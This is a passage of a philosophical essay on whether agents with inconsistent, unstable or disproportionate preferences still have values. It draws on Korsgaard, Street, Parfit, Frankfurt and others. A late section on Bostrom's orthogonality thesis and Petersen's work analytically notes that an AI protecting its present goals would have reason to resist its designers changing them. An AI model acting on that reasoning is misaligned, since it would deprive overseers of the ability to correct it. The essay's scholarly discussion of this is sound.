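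*Agency and Responsibility* offers a less troubling counterexample, in which Mary cheats on her taxes to pay for her child's medical treatment. She intends to cheat only once because she is afraid of getting caught. She seems to be in full control of herself, yet she does not will that she should cheat whenever money is short. But Korsgaard could reply that Mary's reason is general but limited, something like "cheat when a child's treatment depends on it, but not so often that you are likely to get caught." Mary would presumably say that another parent in her position had the same reason.

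A commenter on Smith's post challenged the fifth step instead, asking why a person can't be just a collection of impulses, and perhaps a fickle or complicated person. Velleman (2020) gives this idea some support in *Self to Self*. He denies that the self is a distinct part of anyone's psychology, and he separates a person's sense of who she is from her being one person. If her picture of herself becomes incoherent, she may feel that she no longer knows who she is, but nobody doubts that she is the same person as before. Korsgaard can accept this, because she needs unity in what the person does, and one human being can exist through a great deal of disunity in her actions.

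The same reader said that when he corrects a misspelling, he gives no thought to future misspellings. That is surely true, but it is a weak objection, because someone can hold a principle without thinking about it. The reader would correct the same mistake on the next page, and if somebody showed him that he had missed it, he would see it as an oversight.

The argument makes a fair case that an agent needs some commitment that outlasts a momentary impulse. It does not show that the commitment must be a universal law, and even a universal law need not be a moral one. Suppose two people want the same object, and each has a reason to shoot the other to get it. Korsgaard points out that each could admit that the other has such a reason and still try to shoot first. She therefore distinguishes the categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they can will as universal laws,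 from the moral law, which tells them to act only on principles that all rational beings could follow together in a workable system of cooperation. *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (2011) accepts her account of why morality binds people but treats it as an open question which moral theory follows.

Korsgaard appeals to unity over time to get from the first law to the second. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who expects to inherit land and to grow more conservative. He signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, giving the land to the peasants, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with his future self because he treats his reasons as private, so that his later reasons are merely obstacles to him. In her view, a person stays unified over time only if her reasons have force for her other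 selves, and such reasons have force for other people too.

Garnett doubts the last step. If the nobleman believed that every nobleman owed his land to his own serfs, he would judge his older self by a standard that applied to both his younger and older selves, without sharing any reason with anyone else. The donor could do the same. In January she might foresee that she will hardly care about the library by March, and put money aside for it. If she thinks of her indifference in March as a lapse from her own standard, she has the kind of unity that the nobleman lacks, whatever she thinks about other people's libraries.

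### Bad action and weakness of will

If acting requires following the categorical imperative, a person who violates it seems not to have acted, and then nobody can blame her. Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. A house has to provide shelter, but a leaky house is still a house until it shelters too badly to count as one. Similarly, a bad action is still an action, but a defective one that leaves its agent less unified than a good action would.

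Garnett likes the idea of degrees but doesn't think the argument against particularistic willing allows for them. According to that argument, a person identifies either with a principle or with her impulses, with nothing in between. He thinks Korsgaard has moved from asking whether a person has a constitution to asking how good it is. Quality does come in degrees, but she then has to show that the better sort of unity is necessary for agency. There are also many sorts of unity. A terrorist organisation, for example, can be united in ideology and scattered in structure. Perhaps some agents are unified and others disunified, just as some are clever and others stupid.

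Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, adds that people who do evil often plan it carefully and carry it out as thoroughly unified agents. She also finds a conflict in Korsgaard's account. Korsgaard explains some bad action as governed by the wrong law, such as a law of honour or of prudence. But her defence of morality assumes that the law of a self-governing will is the categorical imperative, which leaves no wrong law for such a will to choose.

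Korsgaard also says that even a shoddy person is trying to follow the categorical imperative, because there is no other way to try to act. *Agency and Responsibility* objects that a businessman who embezzles a pension fund is not trying and failing to be moral. If he were, Kantians, who judge people by their intentions, would have to praise him. This objection may read too much into "trying". Someone who speaks ungrammatically is subject to the rules of grammar because he is speaking a language, even if he is not thinking about grammar. Korsgaard (2024) similarly says in *How We Can Be Free* that attempts at volition can fail to meet volition's own standards. But she also writes there that Kant still had to prove the connection between governing oneself and being moral, so it remains unclear why the embezzler's failure is a failure to govern himself.

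Weakness of will is harder for Korsgaard to explain. *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* argues that if willing something means endorsing a principle in its favour, we cannot make sense of akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement. Suppose the donor judges that her money should go to the wells but sends it to the library. If sending it means endorsing a principle that favours the library, she appears to have changed her mind, yet she still thinks she is doing the wrong thing as she signs the cheque. Korsgaard can call this a failed attempt at willing, but the donor sent the money on purpose.

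Pauer-Studer's own solution distinguishes two kinds of rule. A regulative rule guides people within a practice, and a constitutive rule makes the practice what it is. A rule can be both. If a chess player moves a pawn sideways once, her opponent corrects her and they carry on, but if she keeps doing it, he will eventually say that she has stopped playing chess. Pauer-Studer thinks that the categorical imperative is constitutive of morality in this way, and not of agency as such, so a person who rejected it altogether would lose her standing as a moral agent but could still act.

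The chess example also applies to the donor. If she refuses an appeal that her principle favours, she has broken the principle. If she keeps refusing and correcting her has no effect, she has given it up. She is still an agent in both cases.

### The person who follows every inclination

In the *Republic*, Plato compares types of person to types of city. The democratic person gives each of his desires its turn. Korsgaard's modern version is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then sees a book in a shop window and goes in to look at it. Before he finds it, he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without having the beer, in too much pain to study.

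Jeremy's principle is to do whatever he is most inclined to do, and he applies it to every case, so he is not a particularistic willer. Korsgaard says that he is still disunified, because each impulse gives way to the next, which leaves him "almost completely incapable of effective action".

Garnett can't see which requirement Jeremy breaks. He never fails to take the means to an end he still has, because he drops each end when a stronger desire comes along. Single-mindedness can't be what he lacks, since the tyrant pursues one thing ruthlessly and is supposed to be even less unified than Jeremy. A perfectly just person could also have an evening like this. Suppose the exam matters to Jeremy, the book is a rare present for his father, and he is in love with the friend. He might then make each decision for a good reason and still go home with a headache, having achieved none of his ends.

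If the donor adopted Jeremy's principle and gave to whatever moved her that day, she would hold a principle and keep to it perfectly. But it would be odd to say that she valued the relief of suffering, because suffering wouldn't matter to her on days when it didn't move her. By contrast, the mother who can't sign the adoption papers plainly values her child and may have no principle about it. If people can have principles without valuing particular things, and vice versa, Korsgaard's argument bears much more directly on having principles than on valuing particular things.

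### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) raises a different objection, which would apply even if Korsgaard were right about what agency requires. Enoch imagines a sceptic who accepts that being an agent requires trying to unify oneself, but asks why she should be an agent. She is content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. Enoch compares this with chess, where the aim of checkmating the opponent gives a person a reason to do so only if she has a reason to play.

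Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency differs from chess, because people can stop playing chess and do something else. Giving up agency would itself be something one did, and asking for a reason to be an agent already exercises the capacity for agency. Velleman has made a similar reply. In an example from Korsgaard that supports them, you know that a device in your brain will determine everything you think today. You decide to work, realise that the device must have produced the decision, and rebelliously go shopping instead, then realise that it must have produced that decision too. Trying to outguess the device can't help you decide what to do, so you have to choose as if you were free.

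Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to stop doing something does not give anyone a reason to do it well. Someone who could never stop playing chess might still not care whether she won. This seems right about chess, but defenders of Korsgaard can reply that caring about winning makes sense only because the player has other aims, whereas nobody has aims outside agency.

Whether a disorderly creature has values is a separate question from whether it has a reason to become orderly, but Enoch's shmagent helps with both. Suppose a creature lacked the unity that Korsgaard requires, but on most days looked for suffering, tried to relieve it, and was upset when it failed. If Korsgaard refused to call this valuing, she would need to explain what is missing, besides unity, that makes the distinction worth drawing.

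### Standpoints, caring and wholeheartedness

Several philosophers have tried to say what makes a valuation a person's own without requiring universal laws. Ruth Chang, for example, thinks that the commitments people make to friends and lovers are acts of will, but that someone could have a rational will without making any.

Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, which yields her judgements about what to do, from her motivational system, the set of considerations that actually move her to act. He thinks a person is free when the first governs the second. The two can conflict while each remains intact. For example, a mother may suddenly feel an urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, though nothing in her values supports it. Watson thinks a person can disown any particular end, but only from the standpoint of other ends that she keeps. If she disowned all of them at once,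 she would have no standpoint left, and he thinks she would no longer be an agent. Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion, but Watson's argument doesn't claim that the ends must be general.

Frankfurt began with desires about desires. *Agency and Responsibility*, which prefers his approach to Korsgaard's, contrasts Fritz, who wants to write a paper and is glad to want it, with Mitch, a compulsive hand-washer who wishes he did not want to wash. Only Fritz acts of his own free will. Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so if Mitch can be a bystander to his urge to wash, he might also be one to his wish to be rid of it.

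Frankfurt's later work answers partly with an account of caring. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), he says that a person who cares about something is invested in it, so that she does well or badly as it does. Unlike a desire, caring can't last only a moment, because it involves looking ahead and guiding oneself by what one cares about. Someone who cared about relief would therefore try to revive her concern if she noticed it fading.

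Frankfurt also needed to stop the regress of ever higher-order desires, and "The Faintest Passion" (1992) does so with the idea of satisfaction. A person is wholehearted about a desire when she is satisfied with it. This requires no further act of approval, only that she has no urge to change her state of mind. If she both wants and does not want to be moved by a desire, she is ambivalent, and Frankfurt thinks there may be no definite answer to what she really wants. Others defend ambivalence as a reasonable response to a complicated life.

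Wholeheartedness does not require consistent choices. The mother is wholehearted when she finds she can't sign, although she acts against her own assessment of the reasons. Wanting to be free of the attachment would undermine her caring, and so would losing it a week later.

### Policies that tie a life together

Michael Bratman starts from ordinary planning. If someone intends to travel on Friday, she buys a ticket, turns down invitations, and doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go. Intentions help her coordinate what she does now with what she will do later, so they need to be more consistent and stable than desires. For example, she can't sensibly intend to be in two cities at once, even if she wants to be in both.

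A policy is an intention about a kind of situation, such as the intention to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. In essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), Bratman argues that some policies concern a person's own motives. These policies, which he calls self-governing, settle which desires to count as reasons when deciding what to do, and how much weight to give them. For instance, a man with a temper may adopt a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge. He will still feel the desire, but he won't treat the pleasure of getting even as a reason to do anything.

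This gives Bratman an answer to Watson's question about why any one attitude should represent where the whole person stands. Following John Locke, many philosophers think that someone remains the same person over time through psychological links, such as having memories and carrying out earlier intentions. Self-governing policies help create these links by leading a person to deliberate in the same way on different days. Bratman thinks this role gives the policies their authority, provided she is satisfied with them, meaning that none of her other policies challenges them.

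A policy can also settle what judgement leaves open. If the donor judges that a library is worth between 5 and 25 wells but can't narrow the range, she may adopt a policy of counting it as 15. She needn't believe that 15 is correct, or that other donors should use the same number. But she needs to keep using it for a while, since the policy would settle nothing if she reconsidered it at every appeal.

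### Caring as a pattern of emotion

Bennett Helm's *Emotional Reason* (2001) gives emotions a much larger role. On his account, an emotion has a target and a focus, the thing the person cares about that makes the target matter to her. If the donor fears a drought, the drought is the target and the people who would go thirsty are the focus. Emotions with the same focus belong together, so having feared for those people, she should feel relieved when it rains and sad or angry if someone steals the pump. If she felt nothing on hearing that the wells had failed, there would be reason to doubt that she had really feared for anyone.

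Helm thinks that to care about something is to display such a pattern. The person's desires and considered judgements are also part of it, so she should want to help and think it worth doing. No attitude in the pattern comes first and creates the others. Each one commits her to the rest, and together they make the thing matter to her. A single lapse does not destroy the pattern, but if lapses become too common, the pattern no longer exists.

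The attitudes must fit one another in degree as well as kind. Mild worry about a thing does not fit with despair at its loss. If one loss matters far more to a person than another, she should be more upset by it, try harder to prevent it and be willing to give up more to avoid it. An agent could have perfectly transitive preferences and a principle she never broke, but Helm would still have grounds to question whether she cared about what she claimed to if her responses hardly varied with how much of it was at stake.

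People can care about large disasters without their grief growing in proportion to the number of deaths. Nobody can grieve a thousand times as much for a thousand deaths as for one, so if this requirement were that strict, nobody would count as caring about large disasters. Feelings are only part of the pattern. Someone whose sadness has reached its limit can still judge that the larger disaster is much worse and work much harder to prevent it. If her judgements and efforts don't increase either, it is doubtful whether she meets the requirement.

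### The donor's record on each account

These accounts differ most clearly over the flat record, in which the donor gives $100 for 10 wells and $104 for 10,000. Korsgaard can find a principle in it, such as "give about $100 to any sound appeal for wells," and the donor can will that everyone do likewise. For Watson, if the donor judges in a cool moment that the larger project is a thousand times as important, her values are in order but her motives fail to follow them. Frankfurt would ask whether she is invested in relief and content to be, and she may well be both. Bratman would look for her policy about how to weigh relief. She is violating that policy if it is to weigh relief by the number of people helped, but not if it is only to count relief in favour of a project.

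Only Helm's account gives a reason to object to the flatness itself. If the donor's worry, effort and judgement are all about the same for 5,000 thirsty people as for 5 million, the pattern suggests that she cares about something other than relief, perhaps about taking part. That would be a reason to redescribe what she cares about, not to say that she cares about nothing. One could test this by telling her that a rich foundation will pay for all the wells whether or not she gives. She would be delighted if she cared about relief, but slightly put out if she cared about taking part.

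The accounts differ less over the circular record. If a different feature, such as thirst or upkeep, decides each comparison, the donor may be following a rule for each kind of pair, in which case Korsgaard would not call her a particularistic willer. But these rules don't settle which project to choose when all three are available at once. Watson would see this as a gap in her standpoint. Bratman would see it as a more serious fault, since policies are supposed to be jointly workable and hers are not. Frankfurt has little reason to object, because the donor can care wholeheartedly about both thirst and her home-town library without having worked out how they compare. Helm would treat the circle as a local break in the pattern and would worry only if her feelings about the projects were circular too.

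When the donor values the library at 15 wells, then 25, then 5, Watson's account is the easiest to satisfy, because she has a standpoint each month and he doesn't require it to stay the same. Bratman's is the hardest, because a weight that changes every month without a reason can't coordinate anything. She may intend in January to save for the library and find in March that she has saved for something she barely wants. Frankfurt and Helm would both distinguish her concern for relief, which has lasted, from her attachment to the library, which may be too short-lived to count as caring. For Korsgaard, the donor is revising a principle if she thinks in March that she was wrong in January or is wrong now. If she sees no conflict because January is over, she is close to having no principles at all.

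## The view that consistency is required and proportion is not

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". He said the same of choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, and of wanting what one admits is a lesser good more than a greater one. Many later philosophers have followed Hume in allowing any distribution of weights, as long as an agent's valuations are consistent. Hume did not add that condition, so it needs its own argument.

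### What Hume permits and what he leaves open

Hume argues that passions can't be contrary to reason because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world. He takes being contrary to reason to mean failing to match what one represents. He writes that his anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his thirst or his height does. This is hard to believe, since people are usually angry about something. But his argument would work as well with the weaker premise that passions can't be false, even when they are about something. A farmer's wish for rain is about rain, yet a dry day doesn't show that the wish was false.

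Hume accepts that people call a passion unreasonable in two kinds of case. A man may dread a scratch because he thinks a harmless thorn is poisonous, or he may try to avoid scratches by a method that doesn't work. Even then, Hume says, the fault is in the man's judgement, not his passion. If the man has his facts right, the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" what he wants.

On Hume's view, the man who would let the world end to save his finger is not irrational, but others can still call him a monster and stop him. Hume also suggests why the preference might seem irrational. He thought that people mistake calm passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, for reason because these passions disturb the mind so little. Someone appalled by the man may be making this mistake about their own benevolence.

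Hume's argument doesn't require preferences to fit together, either. If preferences represent nothing, the three that make up the donor's circle can't contradict one another. So unless she has some fact wrong, her preferences are no more unreasonable on Hume's argument than those of the man with the finger. Hume may not even require people to take the means to their ends. He predicts that people will become indifferent to an action when they learn it won't get them what they want, but he doesn't present this as a rule their passions must follow.

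### Requirements built into valuing

The philosopher Sharon Street argues for treating inconsistency differently. She defends constructivism about reasons, the view that things matter because creatures value them. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defines the view in terms of the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who values things. As Schwartz and Velasco explain in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (2018), constructivists think people's practical commitments make claims about reasons true. On this view, the donor has a reason to pay for wells if that follows from her values and the facts.

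For anything to follow from a set of valuations, there must be rules about what follows from what. Street finds these rules in valuing itself. Suppose the donor says she has a reason to end the thirst in a district. She knows she can do it only by paying for a well, but says she has no reason whatever to pay for one. Normally there would be some explanation. She might have forgotten what she knows about the district, or she might think the well costs too much, in which case she has a reason to pay that other reasons outweigh. If she were weak-willed, she would admit she had a reason and fail to act on it. But suppose none of this is true, and she has the end, the means and the denial clearly in mind at once. According to Street, such a person doesn't value ending the thirst at all, whatever she says, and is not making a mistake about her reasons.

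This explains why inconsistency is special without relying on an outside rule that the donor could reject. Asking why she should care about the means to her ends is a little like asking why a promise should commit her to anything, since she hasn't promised if she thinks she has committed herself to nothing.

The test disqualifies very few people, because someone fails it only by knowingly and completely disregarding the requirement. The donor with circular preferences passes, since she does what is needed to carry out whichever project she has chosen. She has values, but they don't tell her which of the three projects to choose when all are available.

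The consistency requirement doesn't determine what anyone must value. It concerns how a person's attitudes relate to one another, and the donor's attitudes would be related in the same way if plaques replaced wells in everything the donor believed and wanted. *Constructivism about reasons part 2* (2010) describes two imaginary creatures, the first to value anything. One valued its own survival and reproduction, the other valued its own destruction, and only the first has descendants. A constructivist denies that the first creature had noticed a value that the other missed.

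The requirement doesn't fix weights either, but the donor with the flat record can sometimes violate it. If her end is to relieve as much suffering as she can, and someone else is paying, then choosing 10 wells and a mug over 10,000 wells is a poor means to that end, though not if her end is only to do her bit. Internal disproportion is therefore a failure of consistency when the agent's own end depends on amount, so a critic has to find out what her end is before calling her inconsistent.

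Street and Korsgaard both start from what valuing or acting involves. Korsgaard thinks that practical reason as such leads to morality, whereas Street thinks that it supplies only formal requirements and that each person's particular attitudes supply the rest. *Practical Reason Not as Such* argues that some features of people's psychology fall between these formal requirements and particular attitudes, and that these features also help produce people's actions.

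In *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, Barros (2019) accepts most of Street's theory and adds an account of the agent as the coherent set of her values. He offers this partly to stop the regress in Frankfurt's account, and he also gives a constructivist reply to the shmagency objection. His account is hard to apply to the donor with circular preferences, because she could break the circle by dropping any one of the three preferences, and coherence doesn't determine which of them is not really part of her.

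### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case against the view that any weights are acceptable. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) quotes the case, in which a man cares greatly, and equally, about his pains and pleasures on every future day except Tuesdays. He doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, though when a Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone does. He would therefore choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs and no further reason for his indifference. Parfit concludes that some basic preferences are irrational in themselves.

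Anyone who can change this man's appointments for a fee can easily take his money. On Tuesday morning he will pay a dollar to replace the severe operation that day with the mild one on Wednesday. On Wednesday he will pay another dollar to avoid the mild pain and have the severe operation the following Tuesday. He can go on like this for years, paying $2 a week and never having the operation.

Like the shifting donor, he is unstable rather than inconsistent. His ranking changes when Tuesday arrives and changes back when Tuesday ends.

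Street replied in 2009 with a paper defending indifference to future Tuesdays. She imagines a person with this attitude, whom she calls Hortense. Hortense books surgery for a Tuesday and saves a little money by going without a proper anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel unless someone stops her. She might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know the plan and try to escape. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself". Hortense could avoid this conflict by paying for the anaesthetic, and then she would behave much as other people do.

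Hortense has a general principle of a sort, "Ignore pain on any Tuesday still to come", and she applies it every week to operations she has never considered before. On Monday the principle supports keeping her Tuesday appointment, but on Tuesday it no longer covers that day's pain. She therefore has a principle but no scheme of goals that settles when to have the operation. Petersen goes further and suggests that her body may contain two agents, since she doesn't treat her Tuesday self as herself in anything like the usual way.

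Whether Hortense is irrational on Monday depends on whether the reasons she will have on Tuesday already count, and David Sobel thinks they do. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) discusses Sobel's transfer principle, that if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring that about. Sobel compares this principle with the requirement to take the means to one's ends, because both help people serve their own concerns. If he is right, consistency alone gives everyone a reason to avoid their own future agony, however little they now care about it.

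Shemmer thinks this is circular. Sobel justifies the principle by saying that it serves a person's concerns, but the dispute is over whether her future concerns are among those she should serve today. The principle also demands too much. Suppose a scholar will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. The transfer principle implies that he should start helping his future self get rich, even if that life doesn't appeal to him now. Shemmer thinks future reasons only sometimes have authority in the present.

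According to Shemmer, Street thinks that only a person's current attitudes give her reasons. On that view, Hortense isn't overlooking a reason when she books the surgery on Monday; she is just an obstacle to herself. This is consistent with the rest of Street's theory, but it makes the requirements of valuing rather weak, since they allow a person to be in conflict with herself all her life.

### The coherent eccentric

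Street also describes a man whose indifference causes no such conflict. She calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics, meaning agents whose bizarre values fit together perfectly. Because of some strange evolutionary history, this man's psychology changes every seven days, so that on Tuesdays he still feels pain, but with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't mind Tuesday's pain before, during or after it, so he keeps his appointments without needing thugs.

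Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, calls this man Indy and points out that his indifference has little to do with Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. His experiences differ on Tuesdays, and his preferences may reflect that difference. Petersen agrees that Indy is coherent, and thinks this is because Indy is always avoiding distress. So Indy follows the ordinary principle of avoiding suffering, and he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays.

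Chappell therefore proposes a third kind of man, whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences are about Tuesday itself. If he wrongly believes it is Wednesday, pain feels as bad to him as on any Wednesday. To distinguish him from Indy, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, which can give anyone any experience. One session, on Tuesday, would produce intense suffering that feels exactly as it does on other days, if necessary by making the man believe it is Wednesday. The other, on Wednesday, would produce only moderate suffering.

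If Indy is truly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, he will choose the Tuesday session. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent. Chappell says that Indy no longer seems reasonable if he chooses Tuesday, and concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as it first appeared.

But the man Chappell describes seems to meet every formal requirement. His principle is to give no weight to pain on Tuesdays. It covers every Tuesday of his life and gives the same answer on Monday as on Tuesday. A utility function can represent his preferences. If he says that suffering is what matters to him, then ignoring a seventh of it is disproportionate by his own standard. If he says that only suffering on the other six days matters, his valuations meet his own standard, and Chappell needs a premise about what is worth caring about. Chappell openly relies on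 intuition here. Most people will share the intuition, but Street's opponents can't use it to show that the man lacks values or principles.

It is less clear that such a man is possible. Sobel thinks agony is by definition a state a person dislikes, and that disliking is a kind of desire. If so, anyone in agony on a Tuesday wants it to stop, and can't be wholly indifferent to it. Chappell's man could still feel the desire for relief and refuse to count it as a reason, as Bratman's hot-tempered man does with his wish for revenge. That would take unusual self-control, but it doesn't seem incoherent.

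### The coherent Caligula

The Tuesday cases are distracting because they combine an arbitrary exception with questions about time. Allan Gibbard's 1999 example against Korsgaard has neither. He imagined a Caligula who wants to maximise suffering in the world and is thoroughly coherent about it.

Gibbard's Caligula does better on formal tests than the donor does in any of her records. He prefers more suffering to less, and he values twice as much suffering twice as highly. He can also will that everyone do the same, because he would welcome a world of torturers. His principle therefore passes the categorical imperative, the weaker of Korsgaard's two tests. Though his values are in proportion internally, they are about as far out of proportion externally as values can be.

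Street's theory implies that Caligula has reason to torture people, and many philosophers think this is enough to reject it. Barros accepts the implication and replies with non-indexical contextualism, a view in the philosophy of language. Roughly, when Caligula says that he ought to torture someone and the victim says that Caligula ought not to, they disagree about the same claim, but each may speak truly relative to his own standpoint. The view allows them to disagree without implying that Caligula has overlooked anything. It will not satisfy critics who think Caligula is wrong from every standpoint.

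Those critics don't usually deny that Caligula has values, since they want to condemn those values. If having values required giving things their proper weight, he would do harm without having any evil values to condemn. The case is therefore awkward for Street's theory of reasons, but it supports her claim that a person can have values without giving things their proper weight.

### Filling in the details

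Defenders of proportion can reply that these agents seem possible only because philosophers describe them in a sentence or two. A coherent description would need more detail, and with that detail the agents may turn out to have familiar values, or it may become unclear what they value.

Hume's example of the scratched finger is a good test. A man who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger should take great care to avoid scratches, for instance by wearing gloves all day and keeping away from cats. Since the end of the world would presumably destroy his finger too, he must mind a scratch on it more than its destruction. If he is terrified of small pains and expects to die painlessly, he has an extreme phobia, which is easy to understand. But if he prunes roses with bare hands and shrugs off the scratches, those choices are evidence that he doesn't have the preference at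 all.

The example of Caligula also needs more detail. If he wants to maximise suffering, he must welcome his own. He should also want a large population, and so good harvests and competent doctors, at least until he has enough victims. He should hide his aims from anyone who might assassinate him. For years he might look like a fairly good emperor, and an observer who saw only those years would have no grounds for calling him cruel. His purpose would show only in what he did once he had the power to achieve it. If he exempted himself from the suffering, or enjoyed executions so much that he killed people who might have suffered for decades, his aim would be something more familiar, such as pleasure in domination.

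People can also be wrong about their own values. Shemmer argues that what a person appears to care about often differs from what they really care about. A man who sincerely says he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays may turn out, like Indy, to mind distress whenever it occurs.

This reply shows that bizarre values are harder to attribute than they look, and that a stated preference means little without the choices that go with it. But making a value intelligible doesn't make it proportionate. The man with the phobia still gives a scratch more weight than billions of lives, and Caligula is still appalling when his values are described in full. An agent becomes unintelligible only when no surrounding pattern connects what it wants to anything else, as in Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud. An agent can also have a particular value when an observer is unsure which one it is, unless interpretationists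 are right that values are only as definite as the best interpretations of them. The reply therefore works better against isolated preferences than against disproportion in general.

### Whether intelligence restricts goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) applies a similar separation to machines. He defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

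Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. He takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational, since the man could plan superbly either way. Hume's separation of belief and motive supports Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because some overriding desire might outweigh whatever motives an intelligent system's beliefs produced. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a system may count as having a set of goals only if they are integrated with how it makes decisions. So Bostrom allows that having goals may require something much like coherence, but not that it requires goals with a particular content.

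Petersen thinks coherence might restrict the content of goals after all. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is badly underspecified, since it doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so an intelligent system with a complex goal has to learn what its goal is. This raises a problem that Petersen traces to Hume. If the system corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the system can use overall coherence as its standard, because coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

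He then uses Hortense to argue that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves. Because software can copy and alter itself, a machine will find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. It will also find no sharp line between its earlier versions and its designers, or between their goals and everyone else's. It will therefore try to make all these goals cohere, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is. He gives about a 30 percent chance that any superintelligence would automatically be ethical, and concedes that the argument would not apply to a system with a goal simple enough to specify in advance.

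The early steps show that coherence rules out a goal that both demands and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres long, and a goal of making them from a substance that the system believes doesn't exist. Coherence may also rule out goals that set an agent against its own future self, as Hortense's do. But it still allows many goals. "Maximise paperclips" can coherently be filled in to count tiny clips or to exclude them, and coherence alone doesn't favour the clips that people can use.

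The later steps of the argument fail. An agent that wants its successors to share its goals has no similar reason to adopt the goals of its predecessors. A daughter can know that her parents raised her to run the family shop without gaining any reason to run it. Petersen takes from Bostrom the idea that an agent has an interest in protecting its present goals, but that interest gives the agent a reason to resist changing them to suit its designers. The absence of a sharp line between two things also doesn't show that they deserve the same treatment. Day turns into night gradually, but noon is still a better time than midnight to read outdoors.

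Even if a machine did consider everyone's goals together, it would still have to decide how much each goal counts, and it could consistently give other people's goals no weight. Gibbard's Caligula knows what his victims want. Petersen later treated part of the problem as unsolved. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) lists among the open questions how any system could learn its final values without a further standard for judging them, and whose values it should learn.

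## The view that incoherent agents still have values

The donor with circular preferences still reads about droughts, worries about them and sends money. On the most lenient of the four views, she therefore values relieving suffering, and her circular preferences show only that she is bad at weighing this against other things she values.

Defenders of this view take a value to be a real state of a person. It affects what she notices, how she feels, what she counts as a reason and what she does, and it can keep doing so while it conflicts with another value. The donor's concern about thirst can clash with her attachment to the library only if she has both. People can also stay torn for years, which they could not do if such clashes destroyed the values involved.

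This is a good argument that an agent can have two conflicting values, but it doesn't establish how disordered a single value can be and still count as a value. Even a lenient view needs some limit, because a state that never affected what anyone felt, thought or did would not really be a value.

### How much rationality a value needs

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) looks for such a limit by asking what lets people predict one another. In his example, Sherlock Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire" so that his opponent will run to save a hidden photograph, revealing where it is. Holmes can plan this because he knows what his opponent wants and believes. That knowledge would not help him predict what anyone would do if having beliefs and desires required no rationality. But if it required perfect rationality, no human being would have any beliefs or desires, since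 everyone's time and memory are limited.

Cherniak concludes that having beliefs and desires requires some rationality, but not perfect rationality. A person must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would serve her desires if her beliefs were true. She must also avoid attempting too many actions that wouldn't serve them. Otherwise a creature that acted at random would, given enough time, count as having any desire at all.

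He treats consistency in the same way. A believer must remove some of the inconsistencies among her beliefs, but trying to remove them all would be foolish, because she has better things to do. Mathematicians don't know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but they still count as accepting the axioms.

Cherniak therefore rejects Davidson's claim that preferences must be transitive. He thinks the best explanation of what people say and do is often that their preferences are inconsistent. He may overstate how strict Davidson was, since Davidson usually asked only for a large degree of consistency. But Davidson did doubt that anything could clearly show that a man preferred A to B, B to C and C to A at a single time, and Cherniak seems right to disagree. If the donor gives her three answers in one sitting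 and stands by all of them, it is hard to see what further evidence Davidson could ask for.

Dennett had objected that any standard short of perfection would be arbitrary. Cherniak answers that the particular creature's psychology helps set the standard, because some inferences are much easier for that creature than others. It hardly counts against the donor if she overlooks a remote consequence of her beliefs, but it would count heavily if she could never work out that thirsty people need water.

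This limit follows from what prediction requires, so an interpretationist could accept it too. But Cherniak also uses it to defend the idea that desires are real. If desires required perfect rationality, talk of human desires would be at best a useful fiction.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, uses experiments on reasoning to argue against the stricter requirement. In one, people saw four half-covered cards and had to say which hidden halves they needed to see to check whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only five of 128 university students answered correctly. Some, after uncovering a card that broke the rule, still insisted they had not needed to look at it. Stich points out that these people clearly have beliefs about the cards and defend them vigorously.

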